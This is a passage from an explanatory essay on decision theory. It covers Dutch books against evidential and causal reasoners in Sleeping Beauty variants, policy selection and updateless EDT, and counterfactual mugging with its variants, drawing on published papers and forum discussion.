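An evidential reasoner might deny that what she does in a white room is evidence about what she does in a black one. Conitzer thinks this would be like seeing Kim be kind to someone on her left and drawing no conclusion about how she treats people on her right. We would need a special reason to think the side mattered, such as Kim having poor hearing in one ear.

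Conitzer remarks that the book still works if Beauty is only 99% confident that her choices match. In fact a much weaker correlation will do. Let d be the amount by which accepting in the white room raises the probability that she accepts in the black one. The value of accepting, compared with refusing, is

⅔ × 9 × (1 + d) − ⅓ × 24 = 6d − 2

which is positive as long as d is above 1/3. For smaller values the bookmaker can change his prices. If d is 0.1, he can offer a bet 2 that wins 10 on Opposite and loses 21.5 on Grey, which Beauty values at about 0.17. He combines it with a bet 1 that wins 21 on Grey and loses 20.5 on Opposite. She then accepts everything and loses 0.5 in every world. With suitable prices, any positive correlation is enough.

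An evidential reasoner would avoid the sure loss only if there were no correlation at all. A tickle defence might remove the correlation, but it would also tend to make her two-box in Newcomb's problem.

Abramowitz's objection doesn't protect Beauty from a sure loss either. A bettor who cares about growth is cautious about large stakes, but if Beauty has 100,000, stakes of 20 or 24 are so small that maximising growth is practically equivalent to maximising expected value.

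### Two agents and no memory loss

Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, emphasises that Beauty can't live up to the ideal of keeping whatever information she gets. If the coin lands tails, she is bound to lose what she learned on Monday, so Schwarz asks which fallback rules she should follow. Someone could similarly say that a person whom researchers have drugged will naturally lose money, and that her decision theory is not to blame.

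Conitzer's second version uses two Beauties instead of a drug. The Beauties, called White and Black, think alike and share a bank account whose balance both want to maximise. The researchers wake only White with probability 1/4, only Black with probability 1/4, and both at once, in separate rooms, with probability 1/2. Beforehand, each Beauty takes half of bet 1, which pays if only one of them wakes up. Whoever wakes up can then take bet 2, which pays if both wake up.

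When White wakes up, she assigns probability 2/3 to Black being awake too. If she accepts bet 2, she expects Black to accept as well, so the account gains 18 if both are awake and loses 24 if White is alone. The expected gain is again 4, so White and Black both accept, and the account always ends up 2 poorer.

White knows exactly who she is and what day it is. What she learns on waking is an ordinary fact about the world, so no theory of self-locating belief can help her. (The bright and dim lights did the same job in John's case.)

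Conitzer admits that the conclusion is easier to resist here. Game theorists have long known that several rational agents can do badly together. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two prisoners who each look after themselves get longer sentences than if both had kept quiet. But those prisoners want different things, whereas White and Black want the same balance in the same account. The bookmakers also don't have to know more than their customers, because Conitzer gives each Beauty her own bookmaker, who sleeps and wakes when she does.

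### Restricting EDT

Conitzer's bets exploit correlations between similar decisions. In most of the classic examples, an act is instead evidence about something in the environment, such as a gene or the contents of a box. He suggests that a defender of EDT could fall back on a restricted version that considers only correlations between acts and the environment, though he isn't sure that anyone can state such a theory coherently.

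The line would be hard to draw, as Newcomb's problem shows. Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor who achieves 75% accuracy by tossing a coin. After heads, she fills the opaque box at random. After tails, she simulates the agent and fills the box if and only if the simulation takes one box. The agent makes one choice in the heads world and two in the tails world, and can't tell whether it is the simulation, so the problem has the same structure as Sleeping Beauty. The agent's act seems to be evidence about both the box and a similar decision. On the natural reading, a restricted EDT would still pay in XOR blackmail, because paying there is evidence about termites.

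### Counting the evidence twice

The computer scientist Paul Christiano has described a related error that can arise without awakenings or coloured rooms. An agent gives a mathematical statement X a probability of 50%. A calculator that is right 99% of the time returns "true" for X. The agent is then offered a bet that wins $1 if X is true and loses $1,000 if it is false. At 99% confidence, the bet has an expected value of 0.99 × $1 − 0.01 × $1,000 = −$9.01.

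Now suppose that the universe is so large that N copies of the agent are asking their calculators about X, and that each copy who sees "true" gets the same offer. The agent cares about the total that all the copies earn. It knows that those who see "true" will choose as it does. If X is true, there are 0.99N of them, and together they win $0.99N. If X is false, there are 0.01N, and they lose $10N. The evidential reasoner weights these totals by its updated credences:

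0.99 × $0.99N − 0.01 × $10N ≈ $0.88N

So the agent accepts, as though it were 99.99% sure of X. At the original 50% probability of X, this policy has an expected value of ½ × $0.99N − ½ × $10N, a loss of about $4.5N.

Christiano's explanation is that the agent uses the calculator's report twice. It updates on the report when it forms its belief about X, then uses the report again when it counts how many copies have seen the same one. Counting copies is part of EDT, at least for an agent that cares about all its copies. He would therefore skip the update and use the original probabilities in the EDT formula.

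Halfers can avoid the problem in this case another way. Some copies see "true" whether or not X is true, so a halfer can say that seeing it rules out neither possibility and leaves X at 50%. The evidence then enters the agent's calculation only once, through the number of copies, so the agent declines. This doesn't work in Conitzer's rooms, where seeing white walls rules out a world, so even halfers have to update.

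The same error can arise when the uncertainty is purely mathematical. A reader of Christiano's argument proposed a case that is essentially White and Black with theorems in place of rooms. X is the claim that two independent statements are both true, and each statement has a 50% probability. Half the copies try to prove the first and half the second, and they succeed whenever their statement is true. A copy that has found its proof thinks X is 50% likely. It also knows that all the copies have proofs and can bet on X if X is true, but only half can if X is false. An evidential reasoner who thinks that all successful copies choose alike therefore treats the stakes as twice as high if X is true, and will risk almost $2 to win $1 on an even chance. Averaged over all four combinations of true and false statements, the copies lose money.

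Christiano's argument also applies to a functional reasoner who first updates on the evidence and then considers every place where its procedure runs, since it would count the evidence twice in the same way. Functional and updateless reasoners avoid this double counting when they choose policies from the prior.

### Dutch books against causal reasoners

Causal thirders avoid the Dutch books of Hitchcock, Briggs and Conitzer, but Korzukhin (2020), in *A Dutch book for CDT thirders*, constructs one against them in a generalised Sleeping Beauty scenario. Together with Hitchcock's book against causal halfers, it gives an argument against CDT whether Beauty is a halfer or a thirder. Together with Briggs's book against evidential thirders, it gives an argument for halfing whether she follows CDT or EDT.

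Korzukhin traces the trouble to CDT letting an agent's choice depend on the values of outcomes she knows are impossible. An invented case shows how this can happen. As in the original set-up, Beauty wakes once after heads and twice after tails, and she can accept or refuse an offer each time. After heads, she loses 5 if she accepts. After tails, she gains 1 if she accepts on both days but loses 10 if she accepts on only one.

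Suppose Beauty is a causal thirder and is sure that she accepts whenever she wakes up. If the coin landed tails, refusing now would leave her with a single acceptance and a loss of 10 instead of a gain of 1. If it landed heads, accepting loses 5. The advantage of accepting is therefore ⅔ × 11 − ⅓ × 5, or about 5.7, so she accepts. But she always does the same thing on both days, so the loss of 10 she is trying to avoid never occurs. Always accepting has an ex ante value of ½ × 1 − ½ × 5 = −2. If a bookmaker also sells her a Sunday bet that wins 4 on heads and loses 2 on tails, she loses 1 overall however the coin lands. An evidential reasoner compares accepting every time with refusing every time, and refuses.

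This doesn't contradict the results about causal thirders, because here the outcome of one bet depends on another, which Conitzer's conditions forbid. The sure loss also depends on what she expects herself to do, since she would refuse if she were confident of refusing. Cooper and colleagues cite a theorem by the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein that the best ex ante policy is always compatible with CDT and thirding in problems like these, where every correlation runs through exact copies of the agent. But worse policies can also be compatible with CDT and thirding, as one is in this example.

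Schwarz had defended causal reasoners against this sort of charge in a blog post, *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*. In his example, the experimenters pair a causal reasoner with another causal reasoner, and she would have faced an expected loss of $15 if she had left her box closed. Opening it was therefore rational, even though someone can profit from such pairs. He argues that a Dutch book is supposed to reveal an inconsistency in how an agent values things, and that this one doesn't. An evidential reasoner in Conitzer's white room can give a similar defense on evidential grounds. If she had refused bet 2, she would have had to conclude that she refuses it in the black room as well, and she would have forgone her expected gain of 4.

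## Can an evidential reasoner escape by choosing a policy in advance?

The homeowner, John, Mary and Beauty all make choices that they would have advised against beforehand, by the same EDT formula. To see why, let E be the evidence that an agent has when it chooses. The ex ante value of a policy is then

V(policy) = Pr(E | policy) × V(policy, given E) + Pr(not E | policy) × V(policy, given not E)

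An evidential reasoner who has learned E compares policies only by their expected value given E, ignoring how likely each policy made E and what each policy would do if E were false.

In XOR blackmail, the homeowner considers only people who have received the letter, and compares what those who pay lose with what those who refuse lose. He ignores the fact that his own policy largely determined whether he would get the letter.

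John makes the same mistake. In the version of Torture with bright and dim lights, payers are less likely to be tortured than refusers when a dim red light appears, and also when it doesn't (about 0.06 compared with 0.1). Paying looks better in both cases, yet the captors torture half the payers and half the refusers. The overall rates are equal because payers see the dim red light more often, and torture is more likely when it appears.

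In Conitzer's rooms, Beauty's policy doesn't affect the evidence, since a white room occurs with probability ¾ whatever she does. Her only mistake is ignoring the remaining world, where accepting bet 2 in a black room loses 24.

### Keeping the evidence away

An evidential reasoner who knows about a scheme in advance can try to avoid the evidence. The homeowner can burn the blackmailer's letters unopened, and Fallenstein's trading agent can send the researcher's e-mails to its spam folder. The homeowner doesn't want to pay a blackmailer for good news, but he will if he reads her offer. If the letter tells him nothing he can use, burning it is worth up to $990 to him, the amount he expects to pay if he reads his post.

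Burning the letter is still worse than reading it and refusing to pay, because the letter can be a useful warning. Suppose calling an exterminator early would prevent $50,000 of the damage. A refuser gets the letter only if he has termites, so he loses 0.01 × $950,000 = $9,500 on average, while someone who burns it loses $10,000. If an early call would save more than $99,000, and the homeowner knows when to expect the letter, he will prefer to leave his letterbox open and be a payer rather than burn the letter. He then pays $990 on average, and if no letter arrives, he knows he has termites.

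Someone may also charge the reasoner for avoiding information. Eva pays $2,000 to choose without seeing the light, which is why she ends up poorer than Casey.

To escape, an agent has to choose its policy before it sees the evidence, which isn't always possible. Fallenstein's researcher explains the whole procedure in the e-mail that asks for the money, so an agent that has never heard of her learns of the scheme too late. John is also too late, because he is already looking at a red light.

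### Binding oneself

Instead of avoiding the evidence, an agent could bind itself, that is, irrevocably commit to a later course of action. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2009) examines how much this ability should matter when we judge a decision theory, starting from a case by Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne.

Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces (a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on) and offers them to Eve one by one, faster and faster, finishing within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, so the whole apple is worth 1. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, God will expel her from Eden, a loss of 10. Eve thinks that her choice about one piece has no bearing on her choices about the others. Taking each piece is therefore better than leaving it, whatever she does about the rest. She takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. Evidential and causal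 reasoners both do this. If Eve could bind herself at the start, she would commit to taking, say, the first 100 pieces and then stopping.

Arntzenius and his co-authors blame Eve's inability to bind herself, not her decision theory. Meacham generalises this as the Binding Principle, which holds that a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. Wells rejected this principle when he compared Eva with Casey.

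The Binding Principle would help EDT a great deal. The homeowner would bind himself to refuse, and before the predictor spoke, Mary would bind herself to back the Yankees. It would help CDT less, because a causal reasoner won't bind himself to one-box if Newcomb's predictor made her forecast before he was born. Meacham points out that the principle therefore strengthens the argument from riches. Causal theorists could no longer cite the baseball case in reply, but Newcomb's problem would still count against them.

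Meacham nevertheless rejects the principle. He compares it to an excuse for CDT in Death in Damascus, where the traveller's trouble disappears if he can choose his city by tossing a coin that Death can't predict. But the coin gives him a 50% chance of survival that he didn't have before, so this is a different problem. Similarly, a homeowner who can bind himself has an option that the original homeowner lacked, and doing well with that option doesn't excuse the advice EDT gives to a homeowner without it.

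Like Wells, Meacham would still excuse a theory if no rival could avoid the result without binding. This doesn't help EDT, because he can describe a rival that does. He called it "committal" decision theory in 2009 and "cohesive" decision theory in the version he published in 2010. It ranks strategies by

CoEU(S) = Σ_w ic(w : S) × iu(w)

Here S is a strategy that assigns an act to every decision problem, and w is a possible world. The agent's initial utility for w is iu(w), and ic(w : S) is its initial credence in w on the supposition that it follows S. In the evidential version, this credence is an ordinary conditional probability, while in the causal version it is how likely w would be to come about if the agent followed S. The agent does whatever the best strategy prescribes for its present situation, which requires no special willpower or earlier resolution.

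Meacham admits that cohesive decision theory has odd results of its own. Suppose an alcoholic likes the atmosphere of the local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes there. Under EDT, she should stay at home. But the best strategy is to go and not drink, so under cohesive decision theory she should go, even though she expects to drink once she is there.

### Ranking whole policies

Demski (2017), in *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, describes updateless EDT as the theory you get by having an EDT agent choose a policy as soon as it is born. In the cases here, updateless EDT agrees with the evidential version of cohesive decision theory. Soares and Fallenstein also present policy selection as a promising direction for decision theory.

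The table compares the options both after the evidence has arrived and from the prior. It assumes an infallible predictor and a 1% chance of termites in XOR blackmail.

| | By the EDT formula, given the evidence | Ex ante value of paying or accepting | Ex ante value of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR blackmail | Pay: −$1,000. Refuse: −$1,000,000 | −$10,990 | −$10,000 |
| Torture | Pay: 0.867 chance of torture. Refuse: 0.9 | 0.5 chance of torture, −$1.09 | 0.5 chance of torture, $0 |
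| Conitzer's bet 2 | Accept: 4. Refuse: 0 | −3 | 0 |

An updateless evidential reasoner refuses in all three cases. Accepting only in some situations doesn't help either. For example, if Beauty accepts bet 2 only in white rooms, she wins 9 in two of the four worlds and loses 24 in a third, for an average of −1.5.

Beauty also no longer needs to decide between halfing and thirding, because her policy depends only on the probabilities of the four worlds before she goes to sleep. A bookmaker cannot guarantee her a loss if her policy covers all his bets and she is free to refuse them. A policy that loses in every world has a negative ex ante value on any prior, so it is worse than refusing every bet, which is worth 0.

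Ranking whole policies is important because an updateless agent that ranked single acts would have to suppose "if the letter comes, I refuse" without supposing that the letter comes. The forum post *conditioning on conditionals* points out that it isn't obvious how to do this.

The table conditions on whether the homeowner is a payer or a refuser, a fact about him that holds even if no letter arrives. Conditioning on "if the letter comes, I refuse" gives the wrong answer if the sentence is read in one obvious way, as in elementary logic, where it is true whenever the letter doesn't come. Suppose the homeowner initially thinks he is equally likely to be a payer or a refuser. "If the letter comes, I refuse" then rules out only the possibility that he is a payer with a sound house, which raises the chance of termites from 1% to about 2%. "If the letter comes, I pay" rules out only the possibility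 that he is a refuser with termites, which lowers the chance to about 0.5%, so he would pay.

### Does this cure Mary?

Under updateless EDT, if Mary has to choose one team for the whole series, she should back the Yankees, because that policy has the higher ex ante value.

But a policy can also depend on what the predictor announces. Suppose Mary considers backing the Red Sox when she hears that she will win and the Yankees when she hears that she will lose. If the Yankees are going to win, either announcement would be false. So if Mary adopts this policy, and the predictor always announces something and is never wrong, the Red Sox win every game. If she also expects to hear "win" every time, the policy is worth $2 per game under the EDT formula, compared with $0.70 for always backing the Yankees.

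Meacham excludes this by stipulating that nobody with such a disposition may bet. The stipulation is reasonable because the predictor couldn't keep her record of accurate predictions with such a bettor while the Yankees won 90% of their games. Choosing a policy does solve Mary's problem under this stipulation, but without it she could adopt a policy because doing so would be evidence of favorable game results.

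### When the policy itself is evidence

The same problem can arise without an impossible predictor. The table assumes that payers and refusers have termites equally often. Suppose instead that people who would pay tend to be cautious and keep their cellars dry, so that 0.8% of them have termites, compared with 1% of refusers. The homeowner's expected loss is then 0.008 × $1,000,000 + 0.992 × $1,000 = $8,992 given that he is a payer, and $10,000 given that he is a refuser. An updateless evidential reasoner therefore chooses to be a payer, although this choice does not reduce his risk of termites. A tickle defence would help him if he already knew how cautious he was.

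Isaacs and Levinstein treat cohesive decision theory as free from news management. But its evidential version would pay here for the same reason, though its causal version would refuse.

Demski constructs a case that blocks the tickle defence. Half of a population of robots like smoking, which is worth 10 to them and −1 to the others. A hunter has a list of the robots that like smoking and destroys them whether they smoke or not. Being destroyed is worth −100. A robot uses its tastes when it calculates the value of an act, but its beliefs contain no information about those tastes, and it can't observe its own calculations.

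A causal robot that likes smoking smokes and gains 10. An evidential robot treats smoking as a sign that it is on the list. According to a formula that one reader worked out, if every robot occasionally smokes by accident, the evidential robots that like smoking end up smoking only 1.5 times as often as the others. At that rate, a robot that smokes has a 60% chance of being on the list, and one that abstains has a 50% chance. The extra risk exactly cancels the pleasure of smoking. Choosing a policy at birth doesn't help, because Demski sees no useful earlier position in which the robots would know less.

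Demski concedes that this is a bad way to design an agent. Another reader argued that the robots' calculation is inconsistent, because a robot allows for the possibility that it doesn't like smoking but still values smoking at 10 in that case. So the robot example alone is weak evidence against updateless EDT. The cautious homeowner example is harder to dismiss, since people often don't know why they are disposed to act as they do.

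### The price of choosing from the prior

When updateless EDT gives the right answer, the agent sometimes has to reject the act that now seems best by the EDT formula. The homeowner does this when he reads the letter and refuses to pay, though a causal reasoner would also refuse. If an updateless reasoner leaves the $1,000 when two transparent boxes are both full, both evidential and causal reasoners would disagree with the choice.

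Some people ask why an agent should follow its initial credences instead of its current ones. Meacham replies that this objection begs the question if it assumes that acting reasonably means maximising expected utility using one's current credences. He adds that a strategy can prescribe different acts for different evidence, so the agent doesn't ignore what it has learned. This is fair, but the initial credences still determine how much weight each possibility gets.

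It is also unclear which credences count as initial. Meacham suggests the agent's actual first credences, those it ought to have without any evidence, or those of an ideal subject in its situation. Taken literally, the first option requires adults to use the credences they had as infants. The choice can also determine whether the agent pays. If an artificial agent is switched on with the blackmailer's letter already in its memory, it pays if it chooses its policy from its actual first credences, because it is already certain of the letter, but refuses if it starts from what it ought to believe without any evidence.

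An agent that chooses as if it had not yet seen the evidence has to give weight to possibilities it now knows are false. This saves Beauty money, because accepting would have led to a loss in the possibility she has ruled out. In counterfactual mugging, the possibility the agent has ruled out includes a reward for paying, so the same reasoning leads it to hand over money.

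## Why does an updateless agent pay in counterfactual mugging, and is the payment a loss?

A predictor tells an agent that she tossed a fair coin and it landed tails, so she is asking the agent for $100. If it had landed heads, she would have given the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 on tails. She can predict what people would do in situations that never arise, and the agent knows she never lies. The agent must decide whether to pay.

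The case comes from Vladimir Nesov's forum post *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Nesov rules out the easy reasons for paying. The agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed, so it had no chance to commit to paying beforehand. It will never meet the predictor again, so it can't gain a useful reputation. Nesov also stipulates that the coin is deterministic and lands the same way in nearly all the parallel worlds that some physicists believe in, so few copies of the agent receive the $10,000.

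Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth $0. Once the agent knows the coin landed tails, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0.

Paying remains the better policy even if the predictor is much less reliable or the demand is much larger. If the predictor is right with probability a, a payer expects ½ × a × $10,000 − $50 and a refuser expects ½ × (1 − a) × $10,000, so paying is better whenever a is above 0.505. With an infallible predictor, paying is better for any demand below $10,000, so an agent that chooses its policy from the prior would hand over $9,999 after tails.

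### Which reasoners pay

An updateless agent pays because paying is the policy with the higher expected value before the coin is flipped, and it doesn't choose a new policy after learning that the coin landed tails.

A causal reasoner refuses to pay because paying has no good effects. An evidential reasoner also refuses, because the predictor has already told the agent that the coin landed tails. Pr(heads | tails, pay) and Pr(heads | tails, refuse) are both 0, so paying is evidence only that the agent will have $100 less. In XOR blackmail, by contrast, the agent can't tell from the letter alone whether the house has termites, so paying can still be good news.

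Both refusals assume that an agent who hears "tails" can rule out heads. Suppose instead that when the coin lands heads, the predictor makes her forecast by simulating the agent and telling the simulation that the coin landed tails. An agent that hears "tails" might then be the simulation. Even a causal reasoner who gives this a probability of ½, and cares only about how much money the real agent ends up with, values paying at $4,950, because paying may cause the reward. Nesov doesn't say how the predictor makes her forecasts, and people who discuss the problem usually assume that the agent knows it is the real one.

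Whether a functional reasoner pays depends on whether it updates on the result of the coin flip. In Yudkowsky and Soares's formula, the agent never conditions on what it observes, but uses the observation to determine which output to imagine varying. After tails, it asks what would follow if its procedure returned "pay" when given the input "tails, and a request for $100". Its model still gives heads a probability of ½, and in the heads case the predictor's forecast depends on this output. Paying therefore has an expected value of $4,950, so the agent pays.

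An agent pays because it chooses from the prior. Thinking of its choice as the output of a procedure isn't enough, because a functional reasoner that updated before choosing would give heads a probability of 0. It would still believe that its procedure determines the forecast, but the forecast would no longer affect the money, so it would refuse. TDT, the forerunner of FDT, did not clearly recommend paying, and in 2009 Yudkowsky listed counterfactual mugging among the problems he couldn't solve with it.

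### Comparison with XOR blackmail

In both cases, the agent hands over money and gets nothing in return in its actual situation. The table assumes infallible predictors and a 1% chance of termites.

| | XOR blackmail | Counterfactual mugging |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | $1,000 | $100 |
| What paying changes in the agent's actual situation | Only its bank balance | Only its bank balance |
| Ex ante value of paying, compared with refusing | −$990 | +$4,950 |
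| Evidential reasoner | Pays | Refuses |
| Updateless evidential reasoner | Refuses | Pays |
| Predictor's average takings from a payer | $990 | −$4,950 |

If the predictor plays this game with 1,000 payers and 1,000 refusers, about 500 in each group see tails. Those 500 payers lose $50,000 in total, and the other 500 collect $5 million. The refusers neither gain nor lose money. Among people who hear the request, refusers are therefore $100 better off each, but payers are far richer overall, which is the reverse of XOR blackmail.

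So whether the payment is a loss depends on when one does the accounts. After tails, the payer has a shortfall of $100 compared with a refuser, and the money has bought nothing. Before the toss, the same disposition is worth $4,950. It isn't a sure loss, because the payer gains if the coin lands heads. Nor is it much of a business opportunity, because a predictor who keeps her word loses money on average. (A swindler who only pretends to have tossed a coin would do better.)

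It is also harder to defend paying in counterfactual mugging than in some other problems where an agent chooses from the prior. In a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, a driver finds a traveller dying in the desert. She will take him to the city only if she believes he will pay her $1,000 when they arrive, and she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for him as losing $1,000,000. Once he is safe in the city, paying does him no good, so causal and evidential reasoners refuse. They can foresee this, so they can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves them to die.

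A traveller who would pay loses 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990 on average, compared with $990,000 for one who wouldn't. More importantly, most travellers who pay in the city are alive because they were going to pay. Similarly, most agents who see two full transparent boxes and leave the $1,000 have a million dollars in front of them because they were disposed to leave the $1,000. But the agent whom the mugger asks for $100 has gained nothing from its willingness to pay and never will.

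### The case for paying

The simplest defence came from a commenter on Nesov's post. If the coin had landed heads, and the predictor had told you that she would have given you $10,000 if you had been willing to pay on tails, you would wish you were the sort of person who pays. So as long as heads and tails are equally likely, you should want to be that sort of person, which means paying when asked. Another commenter replied that the two outcomes aren't equally likely for the agent in Nesov's case, because the coin has already landed tails.

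Defenders usually appeal to commitment. If the agent had known about the game in advance, it could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if it refused the predictor's request. After tails, it would then have to choose between losing $100 and losing $1,000, and even a causal reasoner would pay the $100. Almost everyone agrees that signing before the toss would be rational. A causal reasoner who would otherwise refuse should be willing to pay a lawyer up to $4,950 to draft the contract.

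Yudkowsky and Soares think an agent shouldn't need the lawyer, for the same reason it doesn't need to bind itself before it sees two full transparent boxes. They add that relying on real precommitments is inelegant, expensive and impractical, and that the correct decision theory should endorse its own use. A causal reasoner who expects to face predictors would, if it could, rewrite itself to stop following CDT in those problems. Some causal theorists, including James Joyce, accept this and say that an agent can rationally want its later self to choose differently from how that self will rationally want to choose.

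Joyce's position isn't absurd. If a predictor rewarded everyone who believed that seven was an even number, people would have a good reason to acquire that belief, even though it would be false. Counterfactual mugging differs in that the predictor rewards a disposition to act, whatever beliefs or theory lie behind it. But it doesn't follow that every act the disposition leads to is rational.

Another commenter offered an everyday comparison. A company is selling the last two tickets in a lottery for $100 each, and one of them wins $10,000. You aren't at home, so your friend Bob buys one for you. It loses, and he asks for his $100 back. Two readers replied that you should pay him, though you would never have bought a ticket you knew would lose.

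The comparison makes paying seem less strange, but Bob has claims on you that the predictor lacks. He is a friend, and you may want him to do the same again. He also spent $100 on your behalf, whereas the predictor spent nothing. And Bob might have given you the winnings even if you were not someone who would reimburse him.

### "But the coin landed tails"

A critic can object that the agent would have received the $10,000 only if the coin had landed heads, and it didn't. An agent that cares only about what happens in its actual situation has consistent preferences. It cares about heads while heads might be actual, and stops caring once it learns that the coin landed tails. The average payoff over both outcomes gives it no reason to pay after tails, because that average counts heads, and the dispute is about whether heads still matters.

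This makes it hard for a defender to argue without assuming the conclusion. They can show at most that the agent stops caring about the heads outcome at a foreseeable moment, and that beforehand it would pay to prevent this. That is uncomfortable, but Ahmed accepts the same about an evidential reasoner in Newcomb's problem, who knows that she would choose differently if she saw inside the box.

Schwarz already calls FDT's advice "insane" in the case of the two transparent boxes. Other readers tested their intuitions about the mugging by raising the stakes. In one version, the predictor asks the agent to murder 15 people, and would have revealed the secret of building safe artificial intelligence as the reward if the coin had landed heads. A commenter who was willing to pay the $100 said he would commit the murders too. Judged from the prior, that is the right choice if the secret would have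 saved enough lives. But the coin landed tails, so the agent kills 15 people and does not get the secret.

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher on the foundations of agency, however, thinks the critics' view is an assumption that decision theorists have failed to notice. *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post by Chris Leong, reports that he holds that every argument for maximising expected utility assumes an agent stops caring about a possible world once an observation rules it out. He concludes that expected utility theory is a mistake. If he is right, critics can't cite the standard arguments for expected utility as independent support for refusing to pay, though this doesn't show that anyone ought to care about worlds that have been ruled out.

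### Turning the average into a certainty

One way to challenge the critic is to suppose that the agent can bet on the coin at even odds before the toss. A payer who stakes $5,050 on tails ends up with $10,000 − $5,050 = $4,950 after heads and $5,050 − $100 = $4,950 after tails. A refuser who doesn't bet gets nothing either way. If the refuser does bet, the payer can copy that bet, add the $5,050 stake on tails, and finish $4,950 ahead of the refuser whichever way the coin lands. With the added bet, the payer's advantage no longer depends on averaging over an unreal possibility.

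But Nesov's agent doesn't know about the game in advance, so it can't choose this bet. An agent that did know could have signed the contract instead.

Leong and a forum user called cousin_it independently came up with the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, which needs no side bet. The predictor tosses a coin, tells the agent how it landed, and asks for $100 either way. She then pays the agent $10,000 if she predicted that it would have paid had the coin landed the other way. The agent has four possible policies.

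| Policy | After heads | After tails | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | +$9,900 | +$9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay only after heads | −$100 | +$10,000 | $4,950 |
| Pay only after tails | +$10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The problem is named after the prisoner's dilemma because its payoffs have the same structure, and the agent who sees heads and the agent who sees tails play the roles of the two prisoners. If we hold fixed what the agent would have done on the other side of the coin, refusing is always $100 better. But an agent that pays on both sides gets $9,900, while one that refuses on both gets nothing.

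Leong's later version replaces the reward with a threat. The predictor asks for $1. If she has predicted that the agent would have refused had the coin landed the other way, she does $1 million of damage to it. However the coin lands, an agent that always pays loses $1, and one that never pays loses $1 million.

A commenter said he would refuse because the other side of the coin doesn't exist and he doesn't care about it. Someone else pointed out that the predictor would then correctly predict that he would have refused on the other side, and punish him in the real world. The commenter conceded that he might have misunderstood the problem. Another reader noted that an agent might have a policy of accepting bribes but never giving in to extortion, which would make the threat a poor substitute for the reward. Leong answered by stipulating that refusing can't discourage the predictor and that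 nobody else will ever find out.

### What the symmetric case proves

The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma shows that an agent can't safely ignore what it would have done in a possibility it has ruled out, because a predictor may base real payments on it. A causal reasoner who cares only about actual money refuses to pay whether the coin lands heads or tails, and gets $0. An agent that always pays would have netted $9,900 however the coin landed, so paying is better even without averaging over outcomes that didn't happen.

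But an agent can pay in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma without caring what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way. An evidential reasoner that sees heads can take its own payment as evidence that it would also have paid after tails, and therefore that the predictor will give it $10,000 in the actual world. If paying raises the probability of that by more than one percentage point, it is worth the $100. A functional reasoner that has updated on the coin can reason in a similar way, since which side came up seems irrelevant to its decision. Both agents pay in this dilemma and refuse in Nesov's case. These choices are consistent because in Nesov's case the predictor gives nothing to anyone who sees tails.

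A defender of updatelessness can try to break this correlation by making the requested amounts different, say $100 after heads and $200 after tails. An agent could then doubt that paying one amount means it would have paid the other. If it sees no connection at all, it refuses in both cases and gets nothing, while an agent that always pays gets $9,900 after heads and $9,800 after tails. Updating before choosing then costs the agent money. However, a $100 difference is unlikely to destroy the correlation completely, and even a weak correlation is enough to make an evidential reasoner pay.

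The symmetric case is two counterfactual muggings on one coin, with heads and tails exchanged in one of them. Each is worth $4,950 ex ante. Together they are worth $9,900 for certain, because the agent pays for one mugging and collects on the other whichever way the coin lands. Someone who cares only about actual money can therefore want the pair and still refuse to pay in a single mugging after tails. The principle behind this position is to count what one would have done had the coin landed the other way only when it affects what one actually gets. A defender of paying in Nesov's case still has to show that the agent should care about a reward that it knows it won't get.

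### Where does the one-half come from?

The updateless calculation uses a probability of ½ for heads. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, a forum post written for readers who would pay, discusses where this number comes from. For someone who hears about the game before the toss, the answer is simple, because the two outcomes are equally likely from their point of view. Nesov's agent learns of the game and the result together, so the ½ comes from a point of view it never had, in which it knew the rules but was unsure about the coin.

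If the starting point gives heads a probability h, paying is the better policy when h × $10,000 exceeds (1 − h) × $100, that is, when h is above 1/101. So the objection matters only if the starting point might already rule out heads or come close to it.

The case for paying is less clear if the predictor uses arithmetic instead of a coin. Suppose she asks for $100 if some distant digit of pi is odd, and if it is even, she rewards agents she predicts would have paid. When the digit turns out to be odd, an agent that chooses as if it didn't know the digit pays. An agent that chooses as if it had always known all of mathematics refuses, because it sees that there was never any chance of a reward. Meacham's suggestions about which credences count as initial can thus lead to opposite choices, and it isn't clear how an updateless reasoner should decide how much mathematical knowledge to set aside.

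When choosing its policy, an updateless agent must also consider predictors it never meets. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused the mugger, without asking them anything. Let m be the initial probability of playing the mugger's game and n the initial probability of a visit from No-mega. A policy of paying is worth $4,950 × m, and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × n, so refusing is better if n is more than about half of m. An agent that updated on meeting the mugger, and knew that No-mega would not also visit, could ignore No-mega. An updateless agent can't, because it chooses its policy based on the initial probabilities, which include the chance of a visit from No-mega.

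Other commenters answered that nothing in the story makes No-mega likely, and that an equally unlikely predictor might reward payers, which would cancel her out. This seems reasonable if the agent has no evidence about either predictor. But it means that even an honest mugger's word isn't enough for an updateless agent to decide whether to pay. The agent also needs a prior estimate of how likely it was to meet each kind of predictor.

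## Can an impostor collect from agents who pay in counterfactual mugging?

Nesov stipulates that his predictor is completely honest and that the agent knows this. In the comments on *Counterfactual Mugging*, someone claims to be Omega, says he has just tossed a coin that landed tails, and asks every reader for $100. One reader answers, "I don't believe you," and another points out that he has given them no reason to believe him.

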